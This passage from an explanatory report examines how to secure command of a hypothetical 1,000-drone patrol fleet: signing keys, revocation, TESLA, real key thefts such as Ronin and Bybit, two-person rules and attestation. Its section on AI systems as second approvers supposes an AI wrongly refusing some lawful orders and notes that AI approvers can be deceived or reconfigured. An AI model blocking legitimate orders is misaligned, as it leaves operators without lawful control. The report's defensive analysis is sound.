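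Individual keys slow down orders to the whole fleet because each machine needs its own signed copy. If a signed order takes 60 bytes, a MAVLink radio running at 19.2 kilobits per second, at the slow end of the usual range, can broadcast it in 25 milliseconds. Sending a thousand separately signed copies takes 25 seconds at that speed, or about two seconds at 250 kilobits per second, the fast end. A patrol fleet could probably tolerate either delay.

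Individual secret keys also shift the risk to the command centre, where anyone who copies the list of keys can forge orders to the whole fleet. The commander's private key is just as attractive a target. Owners can protect it with special hardware or by splitting it among several holders, but they still need the key.

### Revoking a key that a drone still accepts

When a key is stolen, the owner has to revoke it by telling every machine to stop accepting it. Drones out of contact don't receive the message. Suppose a thief copies the shared key while 300 of the 1,000 drones are out of radio range, and those drones come back into contact at a steady rate over six hours. The command centre can warn 700 at once, but three hours later 150 will still accept the stolen key, and the thief may be able to reach them even though the command centre can't.

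The revocation itself has to be genuine. If the drones accepted a revocation signed with the stolen key, the thief could revoke the commander's replacement key. She therefore needs a separate key for revocations, preferably one she keeps off the network and rarely uses.

A drone can check whether the authority has withdrawn an officer's certificate only if it can reach the list of withdrawn certificates. Its designers must decide in advance whether it should accept or refuse a certificate it can't check. If it accepts, a thief can keep using a withdrawn certificate by jamming the link to the list, but if it refuses, anyone with a jammer can cut the commander off from her own drones.

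Keys that expire by themselves avoid some of this. Sardana proposes signing keys that last for only one mission. A stolen key then stops working even if nobody has noticed the theft. Someone who steals an eight-hour key at a random moment can use it for four hours on average, compared with 15 days for a 30-day key.

Keys that expire quickly require more handling, work that Sardana says fleets already avoid. Replacing 1,000 individual keys every eight hours means loading 3,000 a day, compared with about 33 a day if each lasts a month. A drone delayed by a headwind may still be flying when its key expires, and would then reject a lawful order to come home. The owner could let old and new keys overlap for a few hours, but that would give a thief with a stolen key the same extra hours. Expiry also depends on the drone's clock.

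Sardana proposes to solve the handling problem by issuing the keys from a small authority carried on board, so that the swarm can continue without its ground station. His abstract also describes a vote that lets the drones agree, without waiting for an operator, to ignore one that broadcasts commands that don't fit its attested mission. He planned to demonstrate both features in simulation and on real hardware. The vote could contain the damage from a single captured drone, but it would be less reliable if an intruder had altered the same program on most of the voters. The swarm might mistake an unexpected but lawful change of plan for an attack. An enemy can also capture the onboard authority.

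### TESLA: revealing keys after use

A shared secret takes little computation to use but is dangerous if a drone carrying it is captured, while public-key signatures are safer but larger and slower. A protocol called TESLA gets much of the benefit of both by delaying the release of keys. The sender authenticates each broadcast with a key that nobody else has, then publishes that key a little later. Receivers store the message until the key is published, then check it. Once the key is public, anyone can use it to forge a message, but receivers will reject the forgery because it arrived too late.

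The receivers also need to know that a newly published key is genuine, so the sender creates the keys as a chain, starting with the last one and applying a one-way function to get each earlier one. In a toy version, the function squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. If the last key is 20, the one before it is 12, because 400 leaves a remainder of 12. The one before that is 47, and one more step gives 75. Before the broadcasts begin, the sender sends the receivers 75 by a route they trust.

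The sender uses 47 in the first interval and reveals it in the second. A receiver squares 47, gets 2,209, finds the remainder 75 and knows that the key belongs to the chain. The next key, 12, leads back to 47 in the same way. A receiver that missed 47 can apply the function twice to 12 and still arrive at 75, so a lost message delays the check but doesn't prevent it. With numbers this small, anyone could find the next key from the published ones by trial and error, but with a real hash function that is computationally infeasible.

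Europe's Galileo satellites have used TESLA with a digital signature to authenticate their navigation messages since July 2025, according to *TBRD* (Veara, Jain and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes using TESLA for Remote ID, the broadcast in which US rules require most drones to give their identity, their location and their operator's location. The rules don't require these broadcasts to be authenticated, so someone can record a law-abiding pilot's broadcasts and replay them near a restricted area to make the pilot appear to be flying there illegally.

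In TBRD, the protected part of the pilot's phone processor generates a chain of keys for one flight. The phone sends the chain's starting value to a trusted server and the keys to the drone. An observer on the ground collects at least two of the drone's broadcasts, uses the key in a later one to check an earlier one, and asks the server whether the starting value belongs to that drone and operator. The observer doesn't need to register anything beforehand or stay online during the flight.

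Veara and colleagues built a working version and compared it with ordinary digital signatures. Signing took 10 milliseconds instead of 1.2 seconds, and authentication needed half as much extra data. They also simulated a swarm of four drones that avoid each other by listening to Remote ID, and report that TBRD countered false and replayed broadcasts that could disrupt the formation. A simulation of four drones is weak evidence about a fleet of 1,000, though most of the work in TESLA doesn't grow with the number of listeners.

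TBRD authenticates what a drone broadcasts about itself, and Veara and colleagues did not test it on orders. It would be useful for orders because a captured receiver contains nothing that can forge the sender's next message. But a drone that received an order this way would have to wait for the key before acting, and it would need to be sure that the order had arrived before the key was released. Veara and colleagues take the time from satellite signals and do not consider spoofing of those signals. They also assume that the server is honest.

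According to the TBRD paper, someone who seized a drone using TBRD in flight could extract the unused keys from its memory and impersonate it for the rest of that mission, but not on the next one, which uses a new chain of keys.

### Stolen and leaked keys

The best-documented theft of a signing key in recent years involved a key belonging to Microsoft. In 2023 a hacking group linked to China used it to forge the digital tokens that a mail server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported that the group had read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

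Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so after one replacement contributed to a major outage. Even with good engineers and ample money, the company left an old key in service because replacing keys was risky, which makes Sardana's explanation for unsigned drone fleets easier to believe.

Most of what the group did with the key also depended on a flaw. Microsoft intended the key for consumer accounts, but the flaw let it open the mailboxes of government departments and companies as well. The servers verified the signature correctly but did not check whether the signer had authority over those accounts.

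Signature checks did not expose the theft because the forged tokens had valid signatures. The State Department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes in a detailed log that Microsoft charged extra for at the time. When the board published its report, Microsoft still had not determined how the group got the key.

The patrol drones can't distinguish a thief who has the commander's key from the commander. If the commander signs 40 orders in a day and the thief adds one, the drones will carry out all 41. Someone could discover the extra order by comparing the drones' logs with a list of what the command centre sent, as long as the thief can't alter both, but only after the drones have obeyed it.

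An attacker does not always have to steal a signing key. In July 2024 the security company Binarly disclosed a problem it named PKfail. Hundreds of computer models had gone on sale with a test key as the master key for Secure Boot, the system that checks the signature on a computer's start-up software. The firmware supplier American Megatrends had created the test keys, labelled "DO NOT TRUST", for manufacturers to replace. The private half of one test key had leaked online. Anyone who had it, and who also had privileged access to an affected computer, could make that computer accept malicious start-up software as genuine.

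Binarly found affected firmware dating back to 2012, so the mistake lasted for 12 years on machines whose checks worked as designed. A contractor who tested the patrol drones with a temporary key and forgot to remove it would leave the same kind of weakness in all 1,000. The commander could guard her own key perfectly and never learn that the drones also accepted another. Inspecting the keys the drones accept is therefore as important as protecting the key that signs their orders. The same is true for the key that signs the manufacturer's updates.

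### Moving to quantum-resistant signatures

An attacker with a sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate a private key instead of stealing it. RSA and the other public-key signatures in common use are all vulnerable to this, so governments are replacing them with post-quantum, or quantum-resistant, methods. New equipment for US national security systems must use these methods from January 1, 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). An executive order has moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030.

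The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on December 5, 2026 have added to the pressure, although the companies said they were not an immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, US agencies had written that the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. The companies did not name an algorithm in their statement, so a fleet owner cannot conclude from it that a particular drone's signatures are unsafe today.

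The newer methods may need replacing too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use. Otto reports that separate research by Anthropic, published days before the joint statement, weakened the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards, one of them for signatures. That research did not break either standard in practice, but it left the company "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run.

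The National Security Agency stressed in its December advisory that the ability to replace an algorithm matters as much as the algorithm's strength, according to Otto. It also told owners to identify equipment they can't update. In a patrol drone, a signature check stored in read-only memory would be one example.

Quantum computers are expected to weaken MAVLink's existing signing much less than public-key signatures, because it relies on a hash and a shared secret. For a fleet owner who uses shared secrets, a captured drone is therefore a bigger threat than a quantum computer. An owner who prefers public keys would need quantum-resistant signatures, which are large. In *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a thread on the ArduPilot forum, a developer proposed using one of NIST's new signatures for commands and a much less demanding shared-secret code for routine reports. Signing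 a command took about half a millisecond on a server-class processor, not a flight computer. Another participant objected that adding four kilobytes to every message was "untenable" for most uses. On the slowest MAVLink radios, a signature of that size takes about 1.7 seconds to send, which is acceptable for a new patrol route but far too slow for steering.

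## Can the two-person rule be carried over to software?

If one key can command the patrol fleet, a thief needs only that key. A two-person rule makes a takeover harder by preventing anyone from carrying out a critical act alone. Armed forces have long applied such rules to nuclear weapons, and software engineers have built their own versions. Software is good at counting approvals but much worse at ensuring that they are independent.

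### How the rule works for nuclear weapons

The US Air Force calls its rule the two-person concept. Its purpose, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), is to "minimize and detect opportunities for a lone individual" to do something incorrect or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon. Both people must have passed a reliability screening and know the task well enough to notice a wrong act promptly. An honest guard who can't tell a repair from sabotage therefore doesn't count as the second person. Staff must report a violation whenever someone alone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happened.

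The department also divides knowledge between people. During some maintenance at missile launch centres, two combination locks secure a door, and nobody may know both combinations. In one arrangement, the maintenance team also puts a numbered seal on the door and confirms the number with someone at another site.

Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon without an authorised code. The U.S. Air Force lists them separately from the two-person concept, which protects a weapon from one untrustworthy person among those who handle it. A coded lock can protect the weapon from a whole group that has it but lacks the code, such as thieves or a rebellious garrison. The United States adopted the locks partly because inspectors in Europe had found armed American bombs on an allied aircraft, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and a single 18-year-old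 American sentry on the tarmac.

A lock is useless if everyone knows the code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said the Air Force had for years set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros, though the Air Force has denied it.

Minuteman crews also rely on physical distance. Two officers in an underground launch centre have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are 12 feet apart, so one person can't turn both. The launch also needs a second "vote" from another launch centre or an airborne command post, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. Two conspiring officers, or intruders who captured one centre, therefore could not launch by themselves. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that crews still work in pairs and confirm each step aloud.

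These safeguards restrict the people who carry out a launch order but not the president, who alone can authorise a launch. A government that copied the nuclear rule for its drones would have to decide whether only technicians and operators need a second person's approval or whether the commander does too. Dividing authority among branches of government is a further step and a matter of law.

### Splitting a key among several people

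The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a mathematical version of the divided combination in 1979. His method, called secret sharing, splits a secret among n people so that any t of them can recover it, while fewer than t learn nothing about it. It works because two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial of degree t−1.

Suppose the secret is the number 42, and any two of three officers should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 15, and draws the line y = 42 + 15x. He gives the three officers the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 57, 72 and 87. If the first and third officers combine their shares, they can see that the line rises by 30 over two steps, so the slope is 15 and the value at x = 0 is 57 − 15 = 42. The first officer alone knows only that the line passes through 57 at x = 1, and each possible slope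 would give a different secret. To ensure that a single share reveals nothing, the dealer does the arithmetic with remainders after dividing by a prime number such as 97, which doesn't change the numbers in this example.

If the secret is a signing key, however, the officers have to reassemble it on a computer to use it, and anyone who controls that computer can copy the key. A threshold signature avoids this by letting at least t of n holders sign without ever reassembling the key. One such method is FROST, short for Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify in *RFC 9591*.

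To illustrate with the same numbers, suppose that signing an order means multiplying the key by a number computed from the order. If that number is 2, the correct result is 84. The first officer multiplies her share, 57, by 3 and gets 171. The third multiplies his share, 87, by −1 and gets −87. Their results add up to 84, although neither officer knows the key or has sent the other a share. The multipliers, 3 and −1, depend on the order's number and on which officers take part.

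In this toy version, anyone who saw the 171 could divide it by 3 and learn the first officer's share. FROST prevents this by having each signer mix in new random numbers. The signers exchange commitments to those numbers in a first round of messages and produce their parts of the signature in a second.

The combined signature looks like an ordinary signature from one signer. A drone that already accepts this type of signature can check it with one stored public key, and the message doesn't get longer. But the signature doesn't show which officers signed. If each officer attached a separate signature instead, the messages would be longer, but investigators could later see whose keys were used.

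FROST is secure only if attackers control fewer than the t holders needed to sign and the shares were created and distributed safely. A dealer who creates the key knows all of it, at least briefly, so the holders may prefer to generate it jointly. FROST also doesn't resist attacks by quantum computers. Separate quantum-resistant signatures would, but three of them, at four kilobytes each, would take about five seconds to send over the slowest MAVLink radio.

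### Key ceremonies and compulsory code review

A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed procedure for creating or using an important key. The best-known one protects the root of the internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, keeps the root signing key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites in the United States. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, and at least three normally have to take part before staff can operate a device. ICANN publishes the script and broadcasts the ceremony, which usually takes place four times a year.

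Even this system has had trouble getting everyone together. In February 2020 a faulty safe lock delayed a ceremony by several days. Two months later, when the pandemic prevented travel, some of the volunteers sent the keys to their deposit boxes to ICANN's staff and watched by video. The staff also produced enough signatures for nine months instead of the usual three, to put off the next meeting. The ceremony went ahead, but one organisation held several people's keys.

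Software companies apply a two-person rule to the programs themselves. Google engineers describe code review, in which a second person checks a change before it takes effect, as a form of "multi-party authorization". Most of Google's source code needs approval from at least one engineer other than its author. In many companies this would be only a policy that an employee with enough access could ignore, but *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how Google enforces it automatically.

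When someone asks to run a program at Google, a central controller, Borg, checks a signed record of the source code the program was built from. By default, the code must come from the repository where changes are reviewed. If it doesn't, Borg does not start the program or give it the credentials it needs to reach other services, even if the person asking is otherwise authorised to run it. Google also checks running programs at least once a day and requires a review of any change to the rules.

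The patrol fleet's equivalent would be an update system that rejected any program without proof of a second approval. This would make it harder for a lone employee of the manufacturer to add a hidden function. It wouldn't help if the reviewer colluded with the author or failed to understand the change. Google also acknowledges that human review before deployment doesn't suit some work, notably the repeated experiments in developing machine-learning code, and it uses other controls there. The trained AI model on a patrol drone would be even harder to review.

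### How many approvals to require

Requiring more approvals makes a takeover harder but also makes lawful orders more likely to be blocked. Suppose each key holder has a 5 percent chance of being compromised and a separate 10 percent chance of being unreachable.

| Rule | Chance that enough holders are compromised | Chance that a lawful order is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 19% |
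| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |

When two holders must both agree, an attacker needs both, so the chance of a takeover is 5 percent of 5 percent, or 0.25 percent. But the order has to wait if either holder is unreachable, which happens 19 percent of the time. Adding a third holder while still requiring two approvals gives the attacker three pairs to choose from, which almost triples the risk of a takeover, but it reduces the chance of a blocked order to 2.8 percent.

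A three-of-five rule does better than a two-of-three rule in both columns, but the owner has to find, train and equip five people and get three of them to examine each order.

The table assumes that the holders are compromised independently. If there is also a 1 percent chance that one bad update compromises all five holders' devices at once, the risk under the three-of-five rule rises from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent. Adding more holders with the same devices can't bring the risk below 1 percent.

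### Ronin: five signatures from one intrusion

The Ronin network, built for the online game Axie Infinity, held cryptocurrency that players had moved there from the Ethereum blockchain. Nine computers called validators each had a signing key, and a withdrawal needed five signatures. On March 23, 2022, a thief used five of the keys to withdraw 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar-linked currency, together worth about $622 million, according to Fortune (2022). The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea.

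The nine validators weren't independent. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of them, and the thief reached all four after compromising one employee, as described in Ronin's *Back to Building*. If the nine had been independent and each had a 5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of losing five or more would have been about one in 30,000.

The fifth key belonged to Axie DAO, a separate organisation. In November 2021 it had allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf to help with a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the thief could obtain the fifth signature from inside Sky Mavis's systems. Breaking into Sky Mavis was therefore enough to satisfy the five-of-nine rule. At the 5 percent risk used above, that made a theft about 1,500 times as likely as it would have been with nine independently held keys.

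The thief signed the withdrawals without involving the people responsible for the keys, so nobody had to deceive them into approving. Sky Mavis, which had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals, noticed the theft six days later, when a user complained that he couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. The separate signatures helped afterwards, because investigators could match them to the five validators.

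Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five because some validators lagged behind the network. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight. If each validator were unreachable 10 percent of the time, the chance of a blocked withdrawal would rise from 0.09 percent to more than 22 percent.

Sky Mavis blamed the small number of validators and planned to have more than 100 eventually. More validators would help only if different organisations ran them. With 100 validators and a threshold of 51, a company that ran 50 and could sign for one more would leave the network as exposed as before.

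### Bybit: several signers and one false display

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on February 21, 2025 was larger, about $1.5 billion, and worked differently. Bybit kept much of its ether in an offline "cold wallet" that required at least three signers to approve a transaction, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The signers kept their keys and signed willingly, but the transaction they approved was not the one shown on their screens.

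Bybit's staff prepared and approved transactions through a web service run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. Earlier that month, attackers had compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and used his access to alter the web page. Web archives show the altered code by February 19, two days before the theft, according to Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*. The code targeted only Bybit's wallets, so Safe{Wallet}'s other customers had little chance of noticing it.

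On February 21 the signers saw what appeared to be a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the funds. Bybit's staff realised something was wrong only after the money had gone, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. The FBI again blamed North Korean hackers.

The signers could have checked the transaction on the separate hardware device they used to approve it, but they didn't verify its full details there, an investigator told Communications of the ACM for *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. That is a fair criticism, though such devices have often displayed complex transactions as strings of characters that few people can interpret, and asking three people to compare those strings is not much better than asking one.

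Bybit stressed that investigators had found no sign of a compromise in its own systems. This makes the case more worrying for the commander of the patrol fleet, because an organisation can protect its own computers and still lose control through a supplier's display.

### What makes approvals independent

A drone that required three signatures would have accepted a command equivalent to either theft. To be useful in software, the two-person rule needs some substitute for the nuclear version's screened personnel and separated switches.

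Physical distance alone does little to stop one person from controlling several signers' devices. Switches 12 feet apart are hard for one person to operate together, but an intruder on a network can reach computers in two cities as easily as two on the same desk. The signers' devices need separate administrators, suppliers and sources of updates. If three officers approve drone orders on workstations maintained by the same technician, he may be able to give all three approvals himself.

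Each signer also needs a readable and accurate statement of what she is approving. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers validate each message so that they don't sign whatever an attacker sends them. Suppose the command centre's screen displays "return 100 drones to base" while the message to be signed adds a stranger's key to the fleet. An officer could catch the difference if her own device decoded the message and displayed its meaning in words, but not if it only repeated the command centre's description.

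A short order such as a new route is fairly easy to display this way, but a software update isn't. An officer can compare the update's hash with the one the reviewers approved, though she has to trust their review.

The Wilson Center describes some remedies that would also suit a fleet. Before signing, Bybit's staff could have simulated the transaction to see where the money would go, or examined the raw transaction outside the web page. A mandatory delay on large withdrawals would have given them time to notice the error and freeze the funds. Unlike the other two remedies, a delay still works after the signers have made their mistake, provided someone uses the time to check.

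Finally, nobody should be able to bypass the rule alone. Axie DAO's forgotten permission made a bypass possible. A dealer who keeps a copy of the full key could also bypass the rule, as could a technician able to install software that doesn't require a second signature. Changes to the drones' software and keys therefore need a rule at least as strong as the two-person rule for orders.

Organisations often want a bypass for emergencies. Google lets a developer run unreviewed code during an outage, but the developer must give a justification, and the system logs the code and alerts the central security team. The Department of the Air Force also allows departures from the two-person concept when an emergency threatens people or the security of a weapon, but requires a report. A report is a reasonable safeguard when someone can still reverse the act, but an alert about an order to fire may reach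 the security team after the drone has fired.

### Which orders can wait for a second person

Some decisions about nuclear weapons take a long time, and nobody minds. Crews change the Minuteman launch codes every year by visiting the missile sites, a process that can take up to 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. For the patrol fleet, supposing that some of the drones carry weapons, a rough division might look like this:

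| Act | Delay it could usually tolerate | What could go wrong if one person did it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Install new software | Days | An altered program reaches all 1,000 drones |
| Add a key that the drones accept | Hours or days | An outsider gains command of the fleet |
| Enlarge the area where drones may use weapons | Hours, if planned ahead | Drones fire where the government never allowed it |
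| Revoke a stolen key | Minutes | The lawful commander is locked out |
| Call off an attack | Seconds | A lawful mission fails |
| Avoid a collision | Less than a second | A drone leaves its route unnecessarily |

The first three acts suit a two-person rule because they are infrequent, can usually wait, and affect much of what the fleet does afterwards. If the manufacturer issues 17 updates a year and two of three holders must approve each one, about one update every two years would be held up because fewer than two holders could be reached. The staff could try again the next day.

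The same rule would be more of a nuisance for routine orders. A commander who gives 40 orders a day would have about one blocked, or seven or eight under a two-of-two rule. Her colleagues would also have to examine 40 orders a day, and people who approve dozens of similar requests may stop reading them and miss a fraudulent one that looks routine, as the Bybit transfer did.

An order to call off an attack should probably need only one person, since a needless cancellation usually does less harm than an attack that nobody can stop in time. But a thief who could recall all the drones by himself could leave the coast unwatched when smugglers or an invading force arrived.

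Revoking a key is the hardest case because it is both urgent and dangerous. If one officer can revoke keys alone, someone who steals her credentials can lock out everyone else. Requiring two officers to agree guards against this, but it lets someone with a stolen key keep control of the fleet while the staff look for the second officer.

For armed drones, two people can approve an area in advance, and the drones can then act inside it without further signatures. This avoids delays in combat, but the approval covers a place and a period of time rather than a particular target, so it won't prevent a drone from firing at something it shouldn't if circumstances change after the two people sign.

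### Can an AI system be the second person?

An AI system would be an attractive second approver. It could respond at any hour, check every line of an update, and examine the fortieth order of the day as closely as the first. In the Bybit case, a system that read the raw transaction independently of the web page might have detected that it didn't match the transfer on the screen. Constant availability would also reduce delays. In the example above, a two-of-two rule blocks 19 percent of lawful orders, but it would block 10 percent if one of the two holders were always reachable.

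The Bybit case also shows how such a check can fail. The exchange already used an AI system to look for suspicious withdrawals, but it didn't stop the theft. A security researcher told Communications of the ACM that such systems often look for unusual patterns, and that a transaction obtained by deceiving authorised people may look normal. This is only weak evidence against AI approvers in general, because Bybit's system probably wasn't designed to inspect the supplier's web page. But an owner does need to know exactly what the AI examines.

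A more basic objection is that other people may control the AI's vote. Its administrators can change its instructions, replace its model or copy its signing key. If one of them is also a human key holder, that person may effectively have two votes. If the same company trained both the AI approver and the onboard drone model it is supposed to check, one dishonest employee there might be able to corrupt both. Five copies of the same model are closer to one key holder than to five, because an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others.

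People may also check less carefully when they know a machine has already approved something. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (September 2025) that this tendency, known as automation bias, grows under time pressure and stress. He also called the language models of the time too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for critical tasks such as intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. Models have improved greatly since then, so brittleness is less of a concern, but they may still be skewed and opaque, and people might trust them more readily as they become more reliable. Shanahan did expect AI to be valuable in work on weapon safety and security, so his argument doesn't rule out using it for checks.

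Accountability is another reason to want a human as the second approver. An officer can refuse an order she believes is unlawful, and if she approves it, a court can later ask her why. An AI system can be built to refuse, but it can't be punished for approving, and responsibility would fall on the people who built or deployed it. Supporters of AI approvers could reply that the rule is meant to prevent wrongful acts, and that a more reliable check would do this better than a tired officer who could be punished afterwards. That reply is stronger for a software update, where the main task is finding errors, than for a decision to use force.

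Much of the disagreement disappears if the AI's approval is required in addition to two human approvals. An attacker then needs approval from both the humans and the AI, so the extra check can't make a takeover easier as long as the humans remain as careful as before. However, more lawful orders would be blocked. If two of three officers must approve and the AI wrongly refuses 2 percent of lawful orders, the share blocked rises from 2.8 percent to about 4.7 percent. Officers would then want a way to overrule the AI, and anyone who could do that alone would again have a bypass.

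If an AI replaces one of the two people, a single person can get an order through by deceiving or reconfiguring it. The replacement can happen without anyone deciding to change the rule. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to write an update for the drones and then approves it himself. The log lists an author and a different reviewer, but only one person was involved.

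## How up to date can the assurance be, and what should a machine do when cut off?

A check shows only the state a drone was in when it was checked. Suppose the command centre attests each of the 1,000 patrol drones every ten minutes. If an intruder alters a drone's software at a random moment and leaves the change in place, the next check comes five minutes later on average and ten at most, and the staff then need time to react. The commander can therefore claim control of the fleet only as of the last good evidence, which may be hours old for drones beyond radio range.

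### How old is too old?

Xiao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Age of Trust (AoT)*, measure the time since a device last passed a check. If takeovers happen at random at a steady rate λ, the chance of at least one during an unchecked period δ is 1 − e^(−λδ). Suppose each drone suffers one takeover per 10,000 flying hours and all 1,000 are in the air. With checks every ten minutes, the unchecked periods across the fleet add up to about 83 hours at any time, so there is a 0.8 percent chance that at least one drone has been taken over since its last check. With hourly checks, the chance is almost 5 percent. But nobody knows the true rate, and the formula assumes that takeovers are independent, while a stolen order key could affect every drone at once.

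More frequent checks take more radio time. In the model that Xiao and colleagues studied, the link carries no ordinary data during a check, so checking in one time slot out of ten takes up a tenth of the capacity. Hsu and colleagues found no practical standard for choosing the interval. Keylime, a widely used attestation program, checks every two seconds by default. Hsu and colleagues considered that too frequent for a large network and chose an interval of 30 minutes to an hour for their own scheme.

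The acceptable age also depends on what the evidence is for. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, simulated an emergency vehicle that asks a roadside computer for a green light, and measured the delays on real equipment in 50 trials. The roadside computer needed evidence that its own software was sound, no older than the time the vehicle needed to reach the junction. At 110 kilometres per hour, the vehicle had to ask at least 17 metres ahead if the evidence was new, 78 metres if it was two seconds old, and 323 metres if it was ten seconds old.

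A patrol drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 12 kilometres in ten minutes. Its owner might accept evidence that old before sending it a new route, but want a new check before letting it enter an area where it may use weapons. Nikou and colleagues also recommend recording why a system refused a request. Staff can run another check if the evidence was too old, but they should ground the drone if it showed tampering.

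If the command centre checks the drones one after another, even 1,000 good results don't show that the whole fleet was sound at any one moment. Malware could sit on the last drone while the first is being checked, then move to the first before the last one's turn. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) addresses this by having all devices measure themselves at the same scheduled time. Each check took 42.5 milliseconds on a small 8-megahertz processor. The paper gives the energy used as 0.0022 milliwatt-hours per check, although its reported power and time imply about 0.0014. Either amount is trivial for a drone, since a motor drawing 100 watts uses that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. But the scheme needs a connected network during the check, and it was not designed to resist jamming.

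### Catching an intruder who leaves before the check

The five-minute average applies only to a takeover that lasts until the next check. If an intruder installs altered software for three minutes at a random time and then restores the original, a check every ten minutes has a 30 percent chance of catching it. An intruder who knows the schedule can avoid the checks.

Drones can record the state of their software while no one is checking them. In *ERASMUS*, a scheme by Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), a device measures its own software on a schedule and stores each result with a time and an authentication code. Malware can delete the records but can't forge them, and a missing record is a sign of possible tampering. The device can also use a secret to vary the intervals, so malware can't predict the next measurement.

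A drone can measure itself more often than anyone collects the results. If it did so every ten minutes during six hours out of range, it would return with 36 records. At about 72 bytes each, they would take roughly a second to send over the slowest MAVLink radio. The commander would still learn of a takeover hours late, but she would know roughly when it began. On a one-gigahertz processor, Carpent and colleagues needed 286 milliseconds to measure ten megabytes of memory and 0.015 milliseconds to hand over stored results. On an 8-megahertz device, measuring ten kilobytes took seven seconds, too long an interruption for a computer that is also keeping a drone in the air. A device could postpone a measurement when busy, but malware could then avoid being measured by pretending the device was busy.

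Measuring more often can't close the gaps without taking up too much of a device's time. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, give an example in which the fastest malware needs a million processor cycles to do its work and a measurement takes 3.6 million. To be sure of catching the malware, the device would have to spend almost 80 percent of its time measuring itself.

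De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon propose hardware that records when the program memory last changed, where no software can overwrite the record. An intruder who restores the original program changes the memory again, so the record shows a time later than the last authorised update. This deals with brief intrusions much better than constant measurement does, but it requires modified chips and was designed for very small processors. It also doesn't detect attacks that leave the program memory alone.

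### Heartbeats and neighbours

Heartbeats are regular messages whose absence may reveal that a device has been captured, as in the DARPA scheme. *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) describes a scheme in which one device issues a new secret in each period and the others pass it along. A device needs the previous secret to receive the next one, so if it misses a whole period, it is locked out. Each device typically sends and receives 104 bytes per period, or about 60 kilobytes a day if a period lasts two and a half minutes. In a simulation, the new secret reached 500,000 stationary devices in less than 2.3 seconds.

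Moving devices were harder to keep track of. When 60 simulated devices with a radio range of 50 metres moved at random over a square kilometre, the scheme locked out a healthy device after 2.4 days on average, usually because that device had not come within range of another in time. With more than 90 devices, it took weeks for this to happen. Patrol drones are often alone for hours, so they would need a much longer heartbeat period.

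Drones that fly near each other can also check one another. In at least nine of the schemes that Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed, neighbours judge a device's measurement. Shrestha and colleagues describe such a scheme for drone swarms, where the drones share results and reach a consensus. Neighbours can find a problem while the command centre is out of range, unless the same bad update has reached them all.

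The published measurements of these schemes mostly cover the time, energy and bytes they use. Every transmission also helps an enemy find the drone, which may matter more for a military fleet, but the measurements do not include this risk. A commander may therefore want her drones to stay silent for long periods even when the link works.

### What a drone can do when the link fails

According to *Remote Attestation* (2020), most attestation protocols treat a device that doesn't answer as compromised. Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, who wrote the paper, consider this inadequate where machines have to keep working, as in a hospital or a nuclear reactor. It would be inadequate for the patrol fleet too, because a machine can lose contact with its operators (a "lost link") for many innocent reasons.

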